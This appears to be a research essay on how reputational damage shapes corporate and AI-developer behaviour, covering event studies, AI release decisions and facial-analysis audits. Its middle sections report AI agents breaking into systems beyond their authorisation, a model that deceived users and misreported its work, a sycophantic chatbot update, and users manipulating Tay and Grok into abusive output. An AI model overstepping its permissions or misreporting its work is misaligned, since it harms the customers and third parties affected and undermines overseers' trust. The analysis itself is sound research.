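The Tylenol victims were customers. Comparing different kinds of wrongdoing within one industry and under one regulator helps show what happens when a company harms people who aren't its customers. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) makes this comparison for companies that British financial regulators punished between 2001 and January 2011.

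The British system offered unusually clean data. In the United States, news of a case can come out over years, through an investigation, charges, a settlement and private lawsuits. British regulators at that time generally said nothing until they had finished, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Private lawsuits by investors were almost unknown. Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements, of which 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They narrowed these to 40 by discarding cases in which news had leaked, compensation was uncertain, the company had changed owners or other news might have moved the share price.

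In 26 cases the company had wronged its customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable financial products, publishing misleading advertisements or telling the market important news too late. In the other 14 it had wronged third parties, for example through weak checks against money laundering or by trading to move a market price. The table gives the average results over three days, as percentages of the company's market value.

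| | Customers or investors | Third parties | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% | −1.68% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.15% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | none | 1.41% |

The figure of nearly nine times the fine is an average over all 40 cases, including the 14 that involved third parties. For companies that had wronged customers or investors, the ratio of the averages in the table is about 18. Companies that had wronged third parties paid larger fines on average, but their shares rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse.

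A company's share price could also fall because it had to give up a profitable practice. Armour and colleagues tested this by comparing offences that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with those that did not, such as failing to protect confidential data. The losses did not differ significantly, which makes lost trust the better explanation. The size of the penalty also did not predict the reputational loss.

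Fourteen cases is a small group, and money laundering has few visible victims. But research suggests that, on average, customers don't react more strongly to pollution, where the harm is easier to see. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that US companies that broke environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value, but only about as much as they paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more value, so investors seem to have priced in little beyond the legal costs.

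*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), a forerunner of that paper, describes 283 cases from 1980 to 1991. One involved a burst tank that spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma, and another involved a chemical company indicted for giving regulators false data about its discharges into a river. Shares fell by 1.58% on average when the first news was an allegation, and by 1.92% when it was a charge or lawsuit. The average fine or damage award was $9.4 million, and the average bill for clean-up or compliance was about $60 million.

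Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis, confirmed its results, and applied the same method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less after these than after the earlier violations, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies that paid them. If the law provides nearly all the deterrence, as these studies suggest, large companies now have less to fear from breaking environmental rules than they did in the 1980s and 1990s.

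The 1999 paper explains the pattern with the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. People who fish downstream lose their catch, but they aren't the company's customers, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Defendants harmed by a court's biased software are in the same position. The electroplating company's customers could leave, but they have little reason to, because their metal parts are as good as ever and a supplier that disposes of its waste properly may charge more.

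Third parties can still hurt a company if they persuade its customers to act on their behalf, as campaigners against Shell did over the Brent Spar. Customers may also decide that a company careless about a river is probably careless about its products, and a local community may refuse to let the company build another plant. But if such reactions were common and costly, they would affect the averages. Third parties usually have to rely on a court or a regulator.

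### How far to trust the share prices

Research on cyberattacks shows that these estimates can be fragile. Earlier event studies mostly concluded that an attack lowers the victim's value. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022 and found a similar average loss, of roughly 0.8%. By the usual tests, this loss was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers then corrected two faults in those tests.

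The usual tests have two faults. They treat each incident as separate evidence, but many of the companies were technology firms whose shares tend to move together, so 167 incidents contain less information than 167 unrelated ones would. They also ignore that share prices swing more widely than usual around bad news, which makes a large average fall more likely to occur by chance. Correcting for these faults lowers the t-statistic, which is the average loss divided by its standard error. Researchers normally call a result significant only if the t-statistic is about 2 or more. In one version of the analysis, with 126 incidents, it was 2.6 before any correction, 2.1 after allowing for shares that move together, and 1.2 after also allowing for the wider swings.

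The estimated loss barely changed, but the data cannot distinguish a loss of this size from ordinary fluctuations, so cyberattacks may still harm companies. The recall and misconduct studies could have similar problems, especially those with few cases or with several from the same industry. The contrast between customers and third parties is better supported, because it appears in different countries and for different kinds of wrongdoing, and the pollution result held up in a replication.

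Of the ten types of incident Celeny and colleagues compared, only data breaches seemed to lower a company's value, by about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion, on average. This would fit the pattern in the British data, since the stolen records often belong to customers. But with ten comparisons, one can easily look significant by chance.

A company's size also affects what its share price can show. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 reports of serious cyber incidents that US companies filed with the securities regulator. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.5% on average over about a week, while larger ones gained 0.4%. The exact figures are unreliable because Block did not adjust for market movements. But Armour and colleagues also found, in most of their tests, that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value.

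Every event study also leaves out failures that never became public or took years to become public, as General Motors' faulty ignition switch did. The studies estimate how much a company loses when a failure is exposed, but not how likely exposure is.

### What carries over to AI companies

The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is that the penalty depends on who was harmed. A chatbot giving a paying customer dangerous advice resembles the Tylenol case, because that customer can cancel, and so can other customers who read about it. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice is more like the people fishing downstream, because the company's customer is the fraudster, who has no complaint about the product. Fear of losing customers should therefore make developers more careful about the answers their models give users than about what users do to other people with those models.

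The size of the penalty is much harder to apply to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent most of their existence without publicly traded shares. Investors reprice such a company only when it raises money, which may be months after a scandal, and by then a new model or a large contract may affect the price more.

Listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have a daily share price, but AI is only one of their businesses. Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and its shares often move by 1.5% a day for no obvious reason. A scandal would have to reduce its value by about 3%, or $60 billion, to stand out clearly. A chatbot failure could cost the company $1 billion in future profit, enough to worry its managers, and researchers would be unable to detect the effect in the share price. The share-price studies of AI incidents face this problem too.

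AI companies can also repair their products far more cheaply. Johnson & Johnson had to buy back 31 million bottles. According to the figures Bromiley and Marcus used, over 30% of Pinto owners who received a recall notice never had their cars repaired. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for every user overnight. This limits the harm once someone has noticed the failure, but it also makes releasing a model early and fixing it later more tempting, because it almost eliminates one of the costs that made carmakers and drug companies careful. Developers cannot, however, recall models that people have downloaded.

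A quick repair may protect the company's reputation better than it protects users. Unlike Tylenol's buyers, who could see the new seals, a chatbot's users cannot tell whether a change has removed a fault or only stopped the one example that reached the newspapers, so they have to rely on what the company tells them.

Users also seldom see what happens to other users, because conversations with a chatbot are private. A person who receives a harmful answer may not recognise it as harmful, or may be too embarrassed to publish it. By contrast, 94% of consumers surveyed after the Tylenol deaths knew that the brand was involved, and carmakers post recall notices to owners. Studies of recalls measure how people react to news that has reached them, so they do not cover the many AI failures that users never hear about.

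## How fear of embarrassment has changed AI release decisions

Share prices are often too noisy to show what an AI scandal costs, but release decisions can show whether managers feared one. Their motives are hard to establish, because a company would sooner call a decision responsible than admit to worrying about headlines. Three kinds of evidence help:

- The company's own words. An executive who admits to worrying about the company's image is more believable than one who mentions only public safety, because the admission is less flattering.
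- Timing. A change of course within days of a scandal is probably a response to it, especially if lawyers and regulators have not yet had time to act.
- Different choices by companies with different amounts to lose. If two companies have similar models and only the one with the more valuable name holds back, fear for that name is a likely reason. The companies may also differ in other ways.

### From Tay to LaMDA

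Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist abuse and praise for Hitler, in some cases just by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised two days after the launch and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Courts and regulators had not had time to act, so the timing clearly suggests that Microsoft withdrew Tay because of embarrassment.

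The episode seems to have shaped Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, which avoided religion and politics so strictly that it rejected harmless remarks. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that Zo was sympathetic when a user mentioned being bullied, but refused to discuss religion when the user mentioned being bullied for being Muslim.

Meta launched a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, on 15 November 2022 and withdrew it two days later. Researchers had posted examples of its fluent nonsense, including an encyclopedia-style article on the history of bears in space. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing the demo, and asked the critics whether they were happy. As with Tay, the withdrawal came too quickly to have been caused by a lawsuit or a regulator. Meta removed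 only the demo, the source of the embarrassing screenshots, and left the model itself available to researchers.

Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, but had let only small groups of outsiders try it by the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. After that launch, staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that the company faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Because Dean was speaking to colleagues, his remark is better evidence of Google's reasons than a press release would be.

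Noam Shazeer, who worked on LaMDA at Google and left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, later complained that large companies saw too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. Character.AI has since faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users, so the caution that frustrated Shazeer may have protected some people.

The comparison between companies supports what Dean and Shazeer said. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, and kept it online even though it also invented facts. LeCun said in January 2023 that Google and Meta both had a lot to lose by releasing systems that make things up. OpenAI was then little known to the public and had few customers to disappoint. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly threatened its search advertising.

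### How ChatGPT made caution expensive

ChatGPT's success raised C in the precaution rule, although Google's reputation was no less valuable than before. Each extra month Google spent testing to protect that reputation now gave people another month to get used to a rival's product.

In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google also planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He called the change disappointing and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

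Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion.

This figure includes the effects of a falling market and other news, although people often cite it as the cost of one wrong answer. The US market fell about 1.1% on the same day. If Alphabet's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, their expected return was about −1.3% and their abnormal return about −6.4%, a loss of somewhat under $90 billion. That loss also reflects Microsoft's demonstration of a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day before and Google's event in Paris on 8 February, which disappointed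 many observers. Investors were probably more worried about whether Google could keep its lead in search than about the wrong answer itself.

Google's managers seem to have responded to the fall partly by checking Bard's answers more carefully and partly by trying to catch up faster. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March through a waiting list and called it an experiment, which was an easy way to lower expectations. In April Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-innovation team, had overruled a risk evaluation in which team members concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai told Bloomberg that senior leaders had shared in the decision and seen an analysis of the risks.

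Google kept LaMDA from the public for about 18 months for fear of embarrassment. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google released a product built on LaMDA's technology, even though the reputational risk Dean described remained. Reputational risk can therefore delay a release for much longer when rivals are also waiting than after one of them has gone ahead.

### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

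Companies still withdrew models after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users. By 2026 the leading developers were also holding models back before release. Anthropic, for instance, offered its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how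 it reported its work to users.

Jain described these two qualities as a trade-off. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to update a set of customer records, but the agent lacks permission to open one of them. A lazy agent gives up on the whole job, while a more persistent one may look for a way around the restriction without the user's authorisation. Training that discourages giving up can encourage such workarounds.

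OpenAI therefore discusses safety in its own statements and does not mention embarrassment. The timing is more open to interpretation. The table below draws on Stanciuc and Kobie and three other reports: Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

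| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent gains access to Australia's Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August | OpenAI pauses parts of its work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| By late September | OpenAI has admitted that its agents breached US government websites and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users |
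| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has dropped GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI holds its developer conference, and AI executives are due to meet President Trump |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents had gone where they should not have. Another such failure in a product sold to the public would have been visible and looked like part of a pattern. The businesses it harmed could also have switched to a rival.

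The earlier failures also changed what OpenAI tested for. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new evaluation, informed by the Hugging Face break-in, that tests whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when tested without the finished product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A developer that has advertised a score of 0% has more to lose if it releases a successor that does worse.

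None of this rules out a sincere concern for safety. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI also suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools, which is a bigger sacrifice than cancelling one upgrade. According to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as in products for users. But we can't tell concern for safety from concern for reputation by looking at the suspension either. The Hugging Face break-in began inside the company during a test, so a manager who cared only about OpenAI's image would also have wanted to make such training safer.

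Government pressure may also have influenced the decision. The news came a day before the meeting with Trump, but that is weak evidence because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the newspaper may have determined the date. The government had also examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials did not ask for any changes (The Next Web, 2026), and an executive order from June made such reviews voluntary. Still, a company that expects stricter rules has a reason to show restraint before anyone demands it. Lawsuits may have mattered too, because OpenAI was already facing several over harm to ChatGPT users, and an agent that exceeded its instructions could have led to more.

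OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as reaching its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI still released it, after a delay and with its most advanced cyber capabilities blocked. It did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported faults were dishonesty and overstepping. This difference fits the share-price studies, in which companies lost trust mainly by wronging their own customers. An agent that misreports its work hurts the customer paying for it, while a cyberattack mostly hurts third parties. Another explanation is technical. A developer can block most requests for help with hacking, but no filter on requests would contain a tendency to misreport work, because it can appear in any task.

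Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI little. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI still released the 6.1 version of Sol, its cheaper model (prices are in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). The next Astra arrived seven weeks after the cancellation became public. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned an extra $100 million in the meantime, and a scandal would have cost OpenAI $2 billion in lost trust. Cancelling the model would then have paid off if it lowered the chance of a scandal by more than five percentage points. With figures like these, a company with no concern for the public would also have cancelled it.

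The case therefore shows that a leading developer will give up a planned release when its tests go badly, at least when the delay is short and its customers would have been among the victims. We cannot tell from it what OpenAI would do if the safer choice meant a year's delay. Earlier in September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised a related concern about previous slowdowns at AI companies, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

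### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

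In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy. He wrote that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. If this is accurate, Anthropic, unlike Microsoft and Meta, was not responding to a scandal of its own.

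Reputation may still have played a part, because companies can also gain trust. Amodei acknowledges this openly in the essay, which describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a responsible practice and "market-like forces" push others to copy it. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as evidence that it believes in the principles it wants lawmakers to adopt. An earlier analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai was less generous, describing the company's policy work as part of a strategy to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. Both accounts treat a reputation for safety as valuable to Anthropic, but they differ over whether the company uses it mainly to improve the industry or mainly to get ahead of competitors.

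The timing fits several motives. The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, as calls for new restrictions on AI were building in Washington (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Such criticism could hurt recruitment. Anthropic's own staff were also pressing for caution. In a post that Fortune quoted in September, the company acknowledged that many employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development.

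The share listing is the hardest of these to interpret. A newly listed company might hesitate to tell investors that its next product will be late, but it might also want to reassure them that it takes care. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided on the delay, so we don't know whether the decision came before or after the listing. Nolan reports that the shares jumped on the news, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss. An event study could add little, because the shares had less than two weeks of trading history.

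Comparing Anthropic with its rivals also provides some evidence, though not decisive, that reputation influences release decisions. Anthropic has presented itself as the careful developer since its founding, so a serious accident would damage its image more than that of a company that had never made the claim. Tylenol similarly lost more from poisonings than less trusted painkillers did. But people who worry about AI risk are also more likely to found a company with such an image and to work there. A careful reputation and sincere concern therefore tend to occur together, and outsiders cannot easily separate their effects.

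People disagree about how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, someone inside the company would probably expose a sham pause. This second argument depends on reputation, because Amodei increased what Anthropic would lose by breaking the promise when he made it public.

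Outside forecasters doubted that the training delay would slow AI down much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated the effect. By the same modelling, keeping up the 14-day wait while progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

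These figures do not measure the benefit Amodei emphasised, better security and alignment for the next model, but they suggest that public attention may be a poor guide to which measures matter most. Headlines focused on the six-week delay, and the waiting period received less notice. Some coverage also confused training with release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. If readers cannot tell a postponed training run from a postponed release, a company can get much the same credit for either.

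Fear of embarrassment is a less convincing motive here than in OpenAI's case, since Anthropic had no comparable failure to explain away and chose to publicise the decision itself. A more plausible motive is the hope of gaining trust among recruits, customers and lawmakers, which is compatible with the concern for safety that Amodei expressed. But hoping to gain trust, unlike responding to a scandal, gives a company no obvious way to judge how much caution is enough. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. An extension into the spring, while rivals released new models, would be much stronger evidence of concern for safety than the first six weeks were.

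### Grok, a chatbot with less to lose

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is close to a test case for what happens when a developer seems to fear embarrassment less. It promoted its chatbot, Grok, as willing to answer questions that other chatbots refuse. Because xAI sells Grok partly on its irreverence, an offensive answer that would damage Google's reputation may do Grok little harm. At times xAI answered journalists' questions with an automatic message accusing the traditional media of lying.

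In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with each user's message. It started publishing those instructions and promised 24-hour monitoring. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network. Its instructions had recently encouraged it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company removed that instruction, deleted posts and apologised on 12 July.

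Public reaction was probably the main cause of these changes, because most came within days, before any regulator could have completed an inquiry. On 9 July, a Turkish court did order a block on some of Grok's posts. But embarrassment did not delay xAI's next model, Grok 4, which the company launched the day after the Hitler posts.

The July posts seem to have done xAI little lasting commercial damage. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Wired reported in August that another agency had dropped xAI from a plan to supply chatbots across the federal government because of the posts, but by late September that agency had signed an agreement with xAI.

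A more harmful scandal followed around the turn of the year, when thousands of X users used Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group in a long-running dispute with Musk, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

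In July, the problem had been text that Grok wrote and X's users read. This time, the images harmed third parties, while the customers who requested them got what they wanted.

The order of events suggests that regulators mattered more this time. Newspapers had covered the images since the first days of January 2026. On 9 January X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, which reduced access but also gave people a reason to subscribe. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. X said only after these actions that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user.

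Press coverage helped to bring in the regulators, so it had more effect than X's first response suggests. But without the regulators, X might have stopped at the paywall. Even the stronger restriction was incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the change, it produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests.

Usage of Grok rose during the scandal. Its share of the US chatbot market reached 17.8% in January 2026, up from 14% in December and 1.9% a year earlier, according to Apptopia research figures reported by Reuters. On 6 January, when the scandal was already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Grok had been growing quickly before the scandal and X promoted it heavily, so the figures do not show that the images attracted users. It might have grown faster without them. But there was no visible loss of users or investors that would have taught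 xAI's managers to be more careful next time.

xAI is only one company, and Musk, who controls it, seems to care less than most executives about hostile coverage, so another company with an equally weak reputation might behave differently. Still, Google held back a chatbot in 2022 for fear of wrong answers, while xAI kept an image tool available for days after the press had shown what people were doing with it.

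### Does bad press win resources for safety staff?

The release decisions don't show how companies debated them internally. Several studies have asked staff who work on the safety and fairness of AI products about these debates. The three described here date from before 2025, and two of them from before ChatGPT, so they are best read as history.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. They found that teams often had no systematic way to check their products for unfair behaviour before release. Some learned of a problem only when customers complained or the press reported it. In these cases, bad press alerted companies to problems as well as punishing them, but it could reveal only problems that outsiders could see.

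In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. They found that organisations most often acted in response to pressure from the media or regulators. Interviewees hoped companies would anticipate problems, but few described one that did. Press attention could win support for their work, but often too late to affect the product that had attracted it.

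*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why such support may not last. It describes staff who struggled to get ethical concerns heard in organisations built around product launches. Managers rewarded measurable results, and a scandal that never happens can't be measured. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these staff relied on, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk.

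The interviews are weaker evidence because people who work on safety may overestimate how much their managers care about the press. Warnings about headlines are one of the arguments they use to persuade those managers. If these warnings work, they may also influence which problems safety staff raise. An employee with one chance to delay a launch has good reason to raise the failure that would look worst in a newspaper, even if another would do more harm.

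In a more recent essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes pressure that came more from recruits than from reporters. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that after a few candidates did so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes had a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party and names no company that changed its behaviour. His account is still plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily work elsewhere. They can also judge technical precautions that most customers would not notice, if the company discloses them.

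## What AI companies repair after a public failure

After a public failure, a company usually fixes something, whether the fault that caused the harm or only the example that reached the newspapers. The best evidence on how far such repairs go comes from facial analysis, which companies were selling years before ChatGPT.

### What happened when researchers named companies

In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. The photographs showed members of parliament, in roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's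 program made no errors and IBM's was wrong 0.3% of the time.

The researchers sent the companies their findings in December 2017, and the New York Times published them in February 2018 with the companies' names. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which Gender Shades had named. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment on whether public embarrassment makes AI companies fix a fault. The table shows the error rates on darker-skinned women's faces, with the 2017 figures as Gizmodo reported them.

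| Company | Named in 2018? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | no | no data | 22.5% |
| Amazon | no | no data | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of the private warning. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they had not improved results for darker-skinned women by making them worse for other people. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the study when they announced their updates, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

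The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so Kairos had already been exposed to some of the publicity. IBM, which Gender Shades had named, performed only modestly better than Kairos by August 2018.

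A company might also have improved its score more than its product. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photographs, but the original paper contained enough information to rebuild the test. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The results differed largely because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

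Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, called the paper misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It said that the researchers had tested an outdated version, and that its own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. It also pointed out that guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a suspect, which is what police do. But face matching had similar problems in much of the industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

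### Did the repairs reach other tasks?

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues checked whether the gains had spread. In October 2019 they tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks, using photographs of 80 celebrities. Auditors had publicly tested Microsoft's and Amazon's products on gender classification, but never Clarifai's. The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled most and least accurately. The four groups were lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

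| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in a photo | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In a later test on celebrity photographs, Amazon had almost closed the gap it had disputed, although these photographs may be easier to classify than the earlier ones. Amazon says it made significant improvements in November 2018, before *Actionable Auditing* appeared, so the paper's publication cannot have prompted them, though earlier criticism might have.

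Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. The figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Age is harder to estimate than gender, and a program that is almost always right can't have a large gap. Microsoft's product identified gender correctly 99.9% of the time but age only 74% of the time, even with an eight-year margin. Clarifai had a smaller age gap than its audited rivals, partly because it estimated almost everyone's age badly. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so they may have been narrowing too.

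The results show that a company can fix one task and leave a large fault in another. Microsoft had nearly eliminated its errors in identifying the gender of darker-skinned women, yet its age estimates were 29 points less accurate for them than for lighter-skinned women. If a shop had used the product to check the age of people buying alcohol, darker-skinned women would still have had good reason to complain.

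Some repairs caused new harm. To make its products work on more kinds of faces, IBM collected photographs from Flickr. The people who uploaded them had permitted reuse, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. The loss of privacy was a diffuse harm, since most of those people would never learn of it.

Critics objected to more than inaccuracy, because a program that works equally well on everyone can still help police track people. The companies were slower to respond to this concern. IBM did not leave the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon did not suspend sales of the technology to police, until June 2020, during mass protests over racial injustice in the United States.

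Later writers still rely on these older studies. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites Gender Shades and a test of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm as examples of audits that changed products. After the test, Twitter stopped using the algorithm for most image previews. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, found such effects fairly uncommon. A before-and-after test is also harder to run on a chatbot than on a gender classifier, which does one task with answers the researcher can check. A chatbot will attempt almost any task, and its developer may replace the model before anyone repeats the test.

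### Which victims get a response

A company can also respond by explaining what went wrong and what it will change. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for such explanations among the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. In 2023, the database's editors began tagging reports that contain a response from the company responsible. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. Only five of those reports were official statements a company had made on its own initiative.

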